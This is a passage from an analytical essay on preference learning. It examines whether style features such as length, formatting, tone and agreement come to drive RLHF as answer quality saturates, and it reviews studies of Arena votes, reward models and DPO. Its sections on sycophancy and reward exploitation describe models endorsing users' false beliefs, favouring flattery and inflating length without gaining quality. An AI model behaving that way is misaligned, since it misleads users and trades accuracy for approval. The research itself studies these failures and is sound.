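| Affirmative phrases | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 88.8% |

The last column is strong evidence that secondary preferences can decide comparisons when content is equal, at least when GPT-4 Turbo is the rater. In the simple model, a person whose noise was as large as their preference for style would choose the answer in the preferred style in 75% of exact ties. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded that rate for every feature, but these pairs always contained a visible difference, which real near-ties may not.

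The test isolates style better for some features than for others. Removing bold type leaves every word in place, but removing a link can take away something the user wanted. The version without the feature was also always the edited one, and some edits may have left awkward text. Bold type isolates style best, and it also produced the highest score. Some reward models also strongly favored certain features, though which ones varied by model.

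People's votes on Arena are harder to interpret, because nobody edited the answers. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, tried to separate style from quality statistically. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the researchers added style to the regression behind the site's rankings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

The strengths of the two models are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient). The vector $z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold elements, and $\gamma$ holds their weights. The researchers divided each difference by the two answers' total and then normalized the result. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

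Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 51% of the time.

Without length in the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the weight for bold text rose from 0.019 to 0.056. Most of the voters' apparent preference for formatting was therefore associated with longer answers. But GPT-4 Turbo reacted strongly to bold type even when the words were identical. If people respond to formatting as weakly as the Arena weights suggest, replacing human raters with a model could make formatting influence late comparisons much more.

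Style had only a small effect on any single vote, but it still moved the rankings because some models differ from others in style in nearly every answer. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emojis to the regression. The weights for length (0.238) and headers (0.029) were close to the earlier values.

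Neither regression controls for the quality of individual answers. A model's strength is an average over many prompts, so it can't show whether the model did unusually well on a particular one. LMSYS noted, for example, that working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. The group called its analysis observational and said it looked forward to running randomized trials.

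Other data on human raters have the same limitation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons that users made during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. But 2,000 tokens is well over a thousand words, and answers that far apart in length probably differ in content too. The blog post *chatbot arena analysis* informally analyzed 98,000 Arena votes, using 11 simple measures of length, layout and tone to predict the winner. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but some of that accuracy must come from differences in quality that correlate with style.

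Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after adjusting for length and formatting. The company suggested that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thinking, but said an unmeasured factor could also explain the correlation. If users do read delays this way, they were using them to judge quality they couldn't easily check. They may use length the same way, which would be reasonable when longer answers are usually more thorough. Once all the answers are thorough, the habit would still influence choices without helping users find the better answer.

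The weight raters give to style also varies with the kind of request. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped adjusting its ranking of search-based answers for style in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. A style weight estimated on one mix of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and found that voters favored the answer on the left, regardless of what it contained. Developers can randomize which answer appears on which side, so that this preference only adds noise to the data. Randomizing doesn't work for length, because length is part of the answer itself. Arena also noticed that models did better when the earlier turns of the conversation came from a model made by the same company. Voters may have liked the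 consistent style, or the models may have been better at continuing text like their own.

### Tone and agreement with the user

Voters also seem to prefer warmth. LMArena adjusted its ranking for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting. Models known for a lively, emotional style, such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, then fell, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. The voters were people, but the comparison again did not hold answer quality equal.

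The best-known evidence on agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which analyzed human comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. A language model labeled the answers for a range of features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. In a regression on those labels, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, other features being equal. The regression controls for quality only as far as the labels capture it, and a model that misses subtle errors will label some flawed answers as truthful.

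In a separate test, the same researchers compared correct answers with well-written answers that endorsed a user's mistaken belief. Both people and preference models sometimes chose the mistaken answer. This is evidence that agreement can outweigh quality, but because one answer was always better than the other, the test didn't measure how strongly agreement counts when answers are about equally good.

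If answer quality has truly saturated and every sampled answer is correct, raters have no chance to reward one that endorses a user's false belief. They can still reward praise or a gently worded correction. The more harmful kind of agreement requires prompts on which some answers are still wrong, or raters who can't tell which ones are. It can also arise where no answer is simply correct. For example, when a user asks for an opinion on a poem they have written, two assessments may be equally defensible, and the rater may prefer the more flattering one.

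### When raters disagree with each other

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgments on answers to open-ended requests, such as asking for ideas, with 25 people judging each item. Language models, reward models and model judges matched the human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about the answers, even though those answers were of comparable overall quality.

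This is one of the few results on how people choose between answers of roughly equal quality, and it gives the hypothesis mixed support. It suggests that personal taste matters, as the hypothesis requires. But if the annotators' tastes conflict, pooling their choices will weaken the effect of taste on training. That changes if developers replace the annotators with a model, which may pick the same answer every time in cases where 25 people would split 13 to 12.

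Annotators who split 13–12 may have had no real preference and chosen at random. They may instead have had firm but opposite tastes, as Slovic's smokers did. Some annotators may have wanted detail and others brevity. Or they may have read the request differently, with some imagining a beginner and others an expert. A single round of votes can't distinguish these explanations. If each annotator judged the same pair again later, consistent answers would suggest taste or a settled reading of the request, and inconsistent ones would suggest random choice. Rewriting the request to say who is asking would then show whether the different readings had mattered.

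What a developer should do about a tie depends on its cause. If the votes are noisy, collecting more will average out the noise. If raters have opposite tastes, the model should adapt to the user, since a compromise on medium length may please neither group. If the request was ambiguous, one answer may have been better for the person who wrote the request, in which case the answers were not equally good.

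### Whether style counts for more as the gap narrows

As quality differences shrink, raters' taste for style decides more comparisons, and it might also grow stronger. For instance, raters who find no difference in correctness might look more closely at layout. None of the studies above measured the weight of style at progressively smaller quality gaps, so they can't settle whether the taste grows stronger.

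*Verbalized Sampling* allows a rough comparison between the equally correct pairs and all 28,283 HelpSteer pairs. The researchers fitted a model to each set, and for the full set they added the difference in correctness scores as a second predictor.

| | Equally correct pairs | All pairs, adjusted for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of typicality, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Weight of typicality, GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
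| Change in odds per standard deviation, Llama 3.1 405B | ×1.42 | ×1.80 |
| Change in odds per standard deviation, GLM 4.5 | ×1.47 | ×1.83 |

Typicality has a somewhat larger weight among the equally correct pairs than in the full set, though the researchers didn't test whether the two weights differ. Raters may turn to style when correctness is tied, but the larger weight could have other explanations. A logistic regression measures weights relative to the noise in people's judgments, so if people judge similar answers more consistently, as Bakshi and colleagues' Arena result suggests, every weight goes up even if their preferences stay the same. The effect of typicality may also level off when two answers differ greatly in typicality, which would lower the estimate for the full set.

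In the lower rows of the table, by contrast, a one-standard-deviation difference in typicality has less effect among the equally correct pairs than among all pairs, because the equally correct pairs differ less in typicality to begin with. Dividing the logarithm of each odds ratio by the matching weight gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the equally correct pairs and about 1.25 for all pairs. Answers that tied on correctness were also about twice as close in style, at least on this measure.

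That matters because the hypothesis holds only if quality differences shrink faster than style differences. In HelpSteer they did, since the gap in correctness scores fell to zero while the typicality gap only halved. But a prediction based on the spread of styles in the whole dataset will overestimate the influence of style when answers tie on quality.

The Arena weights allow a second, weaker comparison. The weight of length was 0.249 in the 2024 analysis and 0.238 in the later one, when voters were comparing newer models. There is no sign here that voters' preference for length grew, but the later regression also adjusted for tone and emojis, and both figures are averages over easy and hard prompts.

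A better test would use pairs of answers whose quality gaps, ranging from large to none, specialists had carefully measured. Researchers would add one feature, such as headings, to a randomly chosen answer in each pair and ask people to choose between the two. They would also have the same people repeat some of the choices to measure the noise at each gap. If answers with headings won more often as the gap closed, but no more often than a constant taste for headings and the measured noise would predict, then raters would only have had more chances to act on the same taste.

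## How secondary preferences enter the learned reward

A reward model can favor long answers more strongly than the raters do, even if the raters' taste never changes. Claim (b) of the hypothesis, that secondary preferences gain weight in the learned reward, depends on whether this effect increases as answers become closer in quality.

### Near-ties alone don't inflate the weight

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of quality $q$ and one secondary feature $s$, such as length:

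$$r(x,y) = w_q\,q(x,y) + w_s\,s(x,y)$$

The score difference in the Bradley-Terry model is then $w_q\,\Delta q + w_s\,\Delta s$. A real reward model is a neural network that doesn't have $w_q$ and $w_s$ as explicit parameters, but this sum lets us work through the fit by hand.

Let the rater's true weights be 1 for quality and 0.5 for length, and let one answer in every pair be longer by one unit. Four kinds of pair then produce these choices:

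| Better answer's lead in quality | Which answer is longer | Rater picks the better answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the better one | 82% | 1.5 |
| 1 | the worse one | 62% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | the better one | 65% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | the worse one | 40% | −0.4 |

The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses) equal the score difference. In the first two rows, the log-odds average 1, which is the quality weight of 1 times a quality lead of 1. Half the difference between them is 0.5, which is the length weight. The two near-ties give the same weights, since their log-odds average 0.1, which is 1 times a quality lead of 0.1, and half their difference is again 0.5.

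A correctly specified model therefore recovers the rater's true weights from near-ties, even though the longer answer wins most of them. Saturation alone does not raise the weight on style, but as quality gaps shrink, style accounts for more of the difference in scores. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's reliance on irrelevant features by the mean square of their contribution to score differences. In the example, this measure stays at 0.25 for length as the quality lead shrinks from 1 to 0.1, while the same measure for quality falls from 1 to 0.01.

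### What does inflate it

The example assumes unlimited data. With 1,000 choices of each kind, the standard error of the quality weight is about 0.05 when the lead is 1, but 0.46 when the lead is 0.1. The standard error of the length weight stays near 0.05 in both cases. Developers would need almost 80 times as many near-ties to estimate the quality weight as precisely as they could with a lead of 1. If the answers tied exactly on quality, developers could not estimate the quality weight from any number of comparisons.

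Such errors can go either way, so they don't favor style on their own, but stopping early does. If both weights start at zero, the first training step moves each one in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected answers on that feature. The quality weight moves about 2.3 times as far as the length weight when the lead is 1, but the length weight moves about 50 times as far as the quality weight when the lead is 0.1. In that case, a run that stops well before it converges will leave quality with too little weight. The exact ratios depend on how the network represents each feature. Mixing in older comparisons with wide quality gaps, as Anthropic did in 2022, would help hold the quality weight in place.

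A problem that is harder to fix arises when the reward model can't reliably determine quality from the text, such as whether a proof is valid, and has only a noisy measure of the quality difference. Suppose the noise is as large as the typical quality difference, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. In a linear approximation, the fit gives length a weight of 0.79 instead of 0.5, and gives the noisy quality measure 0.43 instead of 1. Length gets the extra 0.29 because it helps predict the part of quality that the model can't measure. If length and quality were uncorrelated, the length weight would stay at 0.5 however large the noise.

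Saturation matters in this case, though not quite as claim (b) has it. If quality gaps shrink to 0.3 of their former size and the blur stays the same, the weight on length falls to 0.64, since there is less quality for length to stand in for. But the weight on blurred quality collapses to 0.06. An extra paragraph now adds slightly less to the score than before, yet length counts for ten times as much as visible quality instead of not quite twice as much. (This assumes that developers fit the model afresh to the late comparisons. A model that keeps what it learned from earlier ones would lose less.)

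Length is a reasonable clue to quality as long as longer answers are better. It becomes misleading when the policy learns to add length without adding quality, because the correlation that justified using it no longer holds.

### A theorem about irrelevant features

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026) that features with no bearing on an answer's value generally get a nonzero weight, even with unlimited comparisons from raters who ignore those features.

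The proof covers DPO with a log-linear policy, meaning one that gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that score differences are small enough to replace the logistic curve with a straight line. With one quality feature and one irrelevant feature, the result for the weight in DPO's implicit reward simplifies to:

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(V_q\,m_s - C\,m_q)}{V_q V_s - C^2}$$

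Here $m_q$ and $m_s$ are the average differences between chosen and rejected answers in quality and in the irrelevant feature, $V_q$ and $V_s$ are the mean squares of those differences, and $C$ is the mean of their product.

Under the formula, a weight can become nonzero in two ways. If chosen answers are longer on average than rejected ones, $m_s$ is positive and raises the length weight from the first training step. If length correlates with quality, $C$ is nonzero, and the length weight moves even when chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average.

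The second term subtracts the part of the length difference that comes from quality. When longer answers tend to be better, a rater who cares only about quality will still choose them more often. Forcing the average lengths to match would remove the first term but leave the second, so the model would learn to penalize length. For this reason, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average difference in style, does not by itself eliminate leakage.

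The theorem is consistent with the table of near-ties, where the fit recovered the true weights, because it holds only "generally". The proof excludes cases in which the two terms cancel exactly, because they make up a vanishing share of all possible values of the averages. One important excluded case occurs when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone, with true weight $w$, and score differences are small. Then $m_q = \tfrac{w}{2}V_q$ and $m_s = \tfrac{w}{2}C$, so the numerator is zero, and so is the weight on the irrelevant feature.

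So the theorem applies to raters who depart from that model, as real raters surely do. For example, a rater might ignore length and pick the better answer 55% of the time, whether it leads by 1 point of quality or by 3. Suppose the two leads are equally common, and the better answer is one unit longer in three quarters of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. The fitted reward then gives a weight of 0.075 to each point of quality and 0.025 to each unit of length. A reward linear in quality alone would have to count a 3-point lead three times as much as a 1-point lead. This rater treats the two leads the same, so the fit uses length to make up part of the difference. More comparisons from the same rater would make the estimate of the length weight more precise but would not move it toward zero.

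Collecting more of the same data can't fix this learning error. The error is plausible late in training, because small score differences are most plausible when answers are nearly tied. However, the theorem doesn't imply that the weight grows as answers converge. If every quality gap in the example shrank tenfold and the rater still chose correctly 55% of the time, the weight on length would remain at 0.025. If the rater's accuracy fell toward 50%, the weight would fall too.

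Moya and colleagues tested the mechanism outside the theorem's assumptions. They trained a small neural network on features mixed together so that it had to separate quality from irrelevant cues itself. On pairs where the usual correlation between the two was reversed, it ordered only about 25% correctly, far worse than chance, and more training data didn't help. They also used DPO to train a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value, while attributes such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with it. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels like those in training, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it.

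These demonstrations show that the problem can occur, using correlations the researchers built in on purpose. They don't show how large it is in ordinary preference data, where nobody can cleanly separate irrelevant features from relevant ones. They also show no harm as long as the correlation holds.

### Comparing reward models with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of human and model preferences on ordinary questions. It covers length, list structure, jargon, flattery and agreement, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down. Both answers in each pair were rewrites, so traces of rewriting would not reveal which one was exaggerated. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority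 verdicts with the choices of four reward models and of three commercial language models acting as judges.

The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and contradicted the human majority in 39.4%. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's.

The sizes of those two correlations aren't comparable. A reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time, so one that had correctly learned a 62–38 lean toward longer answers would prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers in every pair. Its choices would correlate perfectly with length, while the raters' choices would show a correlation of 0.24. Part of the apparent exaggeration comes from recording only which answer the model prefers and ignoring the probability it assigns to that preference.

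On average, people mildly disliked these features while the models' scores favored them, and this difference in sign is harder to dismiss. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the raters who labeled the training data, which could explain some of the conflict. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked 2,500 of the training comparisons, and for length, vagueness and agreement, the correlation with the raters' choices was about the same as on the rewritten pairs. For those features, at least, the models seem to have learned a preference that is barely present in their training labels.

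The average also hides large differences between features. When only one answer in a training pair had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models' preference for structure nearly matched people's. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They also favored flattering answers about as often as people did, but on jargon and vagueness they disagreed with the majority more than half the time. The training data explains little of the disagreement over jargon, since raters had chosen the answer with more of it just 54.4% of the time.

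The commercial judges preferred the more flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If a developer uses such a judge to label the comparisons, the judge is the rater, and a reward model that exactly reproduces its preference for flattery has fit the labels correctly.

### Length in DPO's implicit reward

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model processes answers unlike those in its training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human comparisons. The chosen answers were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8% longer in a set of summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average.

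The researchers then used DPO's implicit reward to score answers from the dataset and answers written by the trained model. Length had little or no relation to the reward for the dataset answers, but it explained 30–46% of the variation in reward for the model's own answers. Checking the reward on held-out comparisons would not have revealed the problem, because they contain few answers as long as the model's own.

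Some of that relation may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On text that the trained model writes, each token adds a positive amount on average, so longer answers tend to accumulate more reward even if training never favored length. But this doesn't explain why the answers doubled in length. Park and colleagues found that most of the increase came within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. GPT-4's preference for the model's answers also peaked in that period, while length kept growing.

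That timing fits the early-stopping calculation, in which the feature with the larger average difference is learned first. It is less clear that the timing fits the late-training hypothesis, because the model picked up length at the very beginning, from a dataset that nobody had selected for near-ties.

### More data and larger models reduce the reliance

If a reward model learns to prefer length first, further training might correct it. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that it does. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and used forum votes to decide which answer in each pair was better.

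Early in training, the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy stayed roughly level on the first group and rose steadily on the second. The model had already learned to score longer answers higher, which works for most pairs, so it could reduce its loss further only by learning something that also explained the exceptions.

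The learned reward's reliance on length and formatting marks tended to fall with more data and larger models. When Wang and colleagues had the reward models pick the best of 256 answers from another language model, the picks became shorter as training went on, and the largest model picked shorter answers than a model a tenth its size. The reward models also improved steadily at spotting well-written answers that contained errors or missed the question, the skill they need most if raters' comparisons are to reward anything besides polish.

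Throughout, the models' choices remained more strongly correlated with length and formatting than the users' votes were. The researchers read this as over-reliance, but the caution about +0.36 applies here too. Even a model that had learned the users' preferences exactly would show a stronger correlation than their votes, because its choices contain no noise. The remaining excess could therefore be smaller than it looks, or even zero.

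These results are strong evidence against the idea that preference learning drifts toward style on its own. The reward models behind the newest systems are presumably larger and better trained than those of 2022, which should reduce their learning errors just as the answers they score get closer in quality. Still, *WorldPM* doesn't test saturation. People wrote its forum answers, which vary widely in quality, so adding more pairs keeps supplying clear examples of short answers that beat long ones. A late batch of nearly equal answers from a single model may contain few such examples.

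Scale also can't remove a preference that the raters actually have. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena voters and from GPT-4, *WorldPM*'s predictions didn't improve with more data, and adjusting for style changed the results considerably. On comparisons from trained annotators working under strict guidelines, the adjustment made almost no difference. The models were becoming less sensitive to style than some of the judges whose choices they had to predict.

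### Style can gain weight without any rater

Some developers skip the rater and simply treat the larger of two models as the winner of every comparison. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this teaches style. If the larger model uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then that feature alone predicts the winner with accuracy

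$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, a learner that relies only on headings gets 70% of the labels right. The same pattern holds across new prompts, so a larger dataset doesn't help.

In pairs from two Qwen3 models, the chosen answer was the longer one 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original dataset, which drew on many models and used a language model as judge. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length, but formatting could still reveal which answer was chosen. On math problems, a simple classifier using only features such as bold type and hash marks ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, where chance is 50%.

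One small model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on the original dataset, but lost 0.1 when trained on the single-pair versions. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain with the formatting changed, so they can't be sure that style caused the difference. The original data also benefited from a judge that compared the actual answers. But when they drew the answers from nine models, still without a judge, the average improved for three of the four models they trained. This fits their explanation, because any one model's habits predict the winner less reliably in a larger pool.

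Ordinary preference training has a milder version of this problem when developers pair answers from different models, as Meta did for Llama 3. If the stronger model wins more often and also uses more headings, headings will be more common among the winning answers even if no rater cares about them. The reward model can discount this correlation if it measures quality accurately, but otherwise it will learn to reward headings.

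### How much is preference and how much is error

None of these studies separates the weight on style that reflects rater preference from the weight that comes from learning error, but the balance clearly differs by feature. Rater preference seems to explain most of the weight on list formatting, since reward models favored lists about as much as people did. Most of the weight on jargon and vagueness looks like learning error, because the models favored both while people tended to reject them. Both sources contribute to the weight on length. Arena voters lean toward longer answers, but training can also turn a 5% difference in the data into answers twice as long. Reward models favored agreement roughly as much as people did, while language models used as judges favored it much more.

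More data and larger models should shrink much of the error in the learned reward, but not the part that comes from a wrong assumption about how raters choose or from pairs in which style predicts which answer wins. Raters' preferences also remain in the reward at any scale.

The evidence for claim (b) is weak. None of the experiments measured the weight on style in the same reward model as quality gaps narrowed, and the theory gives no general reason for that weight to rise. The most plausible late-stage failure is that the remaining quality differences are too small or subtle for the reward model to detect, so an unchanged bias toward length or lists explains most of the variation in its scores.

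## Why optimization moves along secondary features once quality is flat

A reward model's bonus for headings can eventually drive most of the changes that training makes, even if the bonus never grows. This follows from the closed-form solution to the training problem, which reweights the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a model can give a wrong answer, a correct plain answer, or a correct answer decorated with headings and bold type. The reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 0.2 for decoration, so the answers score 0, 1 and 1.2. With β at 0.5, their values of $\exp(r/\beta)$ are 1, 7.39 and 11.02.

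| | Wrong | Correct, plain | Correct, decorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reference policy | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After training | 14% | 35% | 51% |
| Late reference policy | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| After training | 0.2% | 40% | 60% |

The odds of the decorated answer over the plain one rise by the same factor in both runs, 11.02/7.39, or 1.49. The early run also raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 86%. The late run can only raise it from 98% to 99.8%, so decoration is almost the only thing left to change.

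The KL divergence between the trained policy and its reference splits exactly into a part for how often the model is correct and a part for how it presents its correct answers. Presentation makes up less than 4% of the divergence in the early run and 60% in the late one. So claim (c) of the hypothesis, that secondary preferences account for more of the policy's movement, holds here even though the reward stayed the same.

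But the total divergence drops from 0.47 to 0.03. Style gets a larger share of a much smaller change, and the decorated share of correct answers goes from 50% to 60% in both runs. Style would drift faster in absolute terms only if something else changed too. Developers might lower β to get more reward out of a model that has stopped improving. With β at 0.1, the late run would end with 88% decorated answers. They might also run several rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced.

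Whether quality is flat depends on the prompt rather than the stage of training. If a model already answers an easy question correctly every time, only the secondary features of its answers to that question can change, even on the first day of training.

### Equal rewards alone don't cause drift

Without the decoration bonus, both correct answers would score 1 and stay equally likely. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, and that lowering β doesn't change this. But a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. They note that at a β of 0.001, the optimal policy effectively has a single answer left. The hypothesis therefore requires a reward that still varies with some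 other feature when quality is flat.

The optimum isn't the whole story, because training approaches it in small steps, and the steps can favor one of two equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a simplified policy with one adjustable parameter per outcome, trained to maximize expected reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes then changes at this rate:

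$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $a$ is an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Two correct answers with equal rewards have the same advantage, so the more common one gains probability faster because training samples it more often. In one test with several equally good goals on a grid, a policy trained this way put most of its probability on a single goal.

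The pull toward the more common of several equally rewarded correct answers weakens as the model approaches saturation, so it is a poor explanation of late drift, even though it requires no rater preference. If 60% of answers are wrong and score 0, a correct answer scoring 1 has an advantage of 0.6, but if only 2% are wrong, its advantage is 0.02. The pull disappears if every answer earns the same reward. A KL penalty also works against it, since the exact optimum preserves the original ratio between equally rewarded answers.

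### Typicality as a tiebreaker

*Verbalized Sampling*, which estimated how much raters favor typical text among equally correct answers, also derives what such a taste does to the trained policy. The paper models the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real value, $\alpha$ is the weight on typicality, and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels out. In the closed-form solution, $\exp\big(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta\big)$ is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the reference policy already there:

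$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

When several answers have the same true value, such as equally good jokes, the last factor is constant, and among them the trained policy is proportional to the reference policy raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. A power above 1 makes the common answers more common. If the reference policy gives two jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2 and the probabilities become 69% and 31%. With a power of 10, they become 98% and 2%. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect.

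The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57 with one base model, can't be used directly in this exponent, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers and a β of 0.1, the power would be only about 1.03. Even a power this close to 1 can have a large effect, because the probabilities of whole answers differ by enormous factors. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality corresponded to about 0.35 points of reward, which at that β multiplies the odds between two answers by about 33, so typicality could decide nearly every answer at the optimum.

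The derivation also treats the base model, which defines typicality, and the reference policy as the same model, but the reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. If they differ, training moves the policy toward text to which the base model assigns high probability, which may not be what the reference policy writes most often. Not every kind of training narrows a model's range, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise states that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can keep the typicality bias, but found that models can also be more varied than their target, depending on the model and the dataset.

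### A feature moves only if it varies

The effect on any feature, not just typicality, follows from a theorem that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove for the exact optimum. Let $g$ measure some feature of an answer, for example 1 if it has headings and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse), the feature's average changes by

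$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,\, r)$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. The approximation on the right holds when β is large, which makes optimization weak.

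In the late run of the three-answer example, the reward's covariance is 0.060 with decoration and 0.022 with correctness, so decoration moves more. In the early run, the covariance with correctness is 0.264, twelve times its late value. Correctness still has five times the weight of decoration in the reward, but the late model's answers hardly differ in correctness.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the approximation becomes

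$$\frac{1}{\beta}\;p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of the reference policy's answers with the feature and $\bar r$ is the average reward with or without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the feature's variance. It is 0.25 when half the answers have the feature, 0.02 when 98% do, and zero when all or none do. If no sampled answer ever flatters the user, the reward for flattery can be as large as you like and training still can't increase it, because there is nothing to reinforce.

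The same factor limits changes in style. Shapira and colleagues also show that as optimization gets stronger, a feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. Growth in decoration therefore also slows once nearly every answer has headings, and optimization next changes whichever features still vary and earn reward.

A feature with small variance can still become more common than the approximation predicts. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a feature worth a full point. With β at 0.1, the exact formula raises the share of answers with that feature to 96%. In practice, training can do this only if it samples such answers often enough to learn from them.

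### When sycophancy rises

Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to answers that endorse a false belief the user has expressed. Under weak optimization, such answers become more common if the reward model scores them higher, on average, than answers that correct the user. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned their choices exactly, it scores them higher when the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction are positive.

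Optimization doesn't always increase agreement, even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, where the error is obvious. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so weak optimization reduces agreement.

Strong optimization can reverse the direction of the shift because the highest scores then matter most. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while a tenth of the corrections are excellent and score 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.3, so under mild optimization (β = 2) agreement becomes more common. Under strong optimization (β = 0.5), the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement becomes rarer. Strong optimization can therefore be safer than mild optimization when the reward model gives excellent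 corrections high scores.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters favor agreement with the user. They used factual questions to which the user had added a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones.

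They then tested whether this difference in scores predicts behavior. They had a separate supervised fine-tuned model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, the sycophancy rate rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The test confirms the direction the theory predicts, but selecting answers by a score that favors agreement was almost certain to produce that result. The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two instructions may have produced different tones as well as different verdicts, and the test didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the apparent reward for agreement may be a reward for sounding encouraging. Some prompts also had no wrong answer, such as one where the user guesses that the model's favorite color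 is blue.

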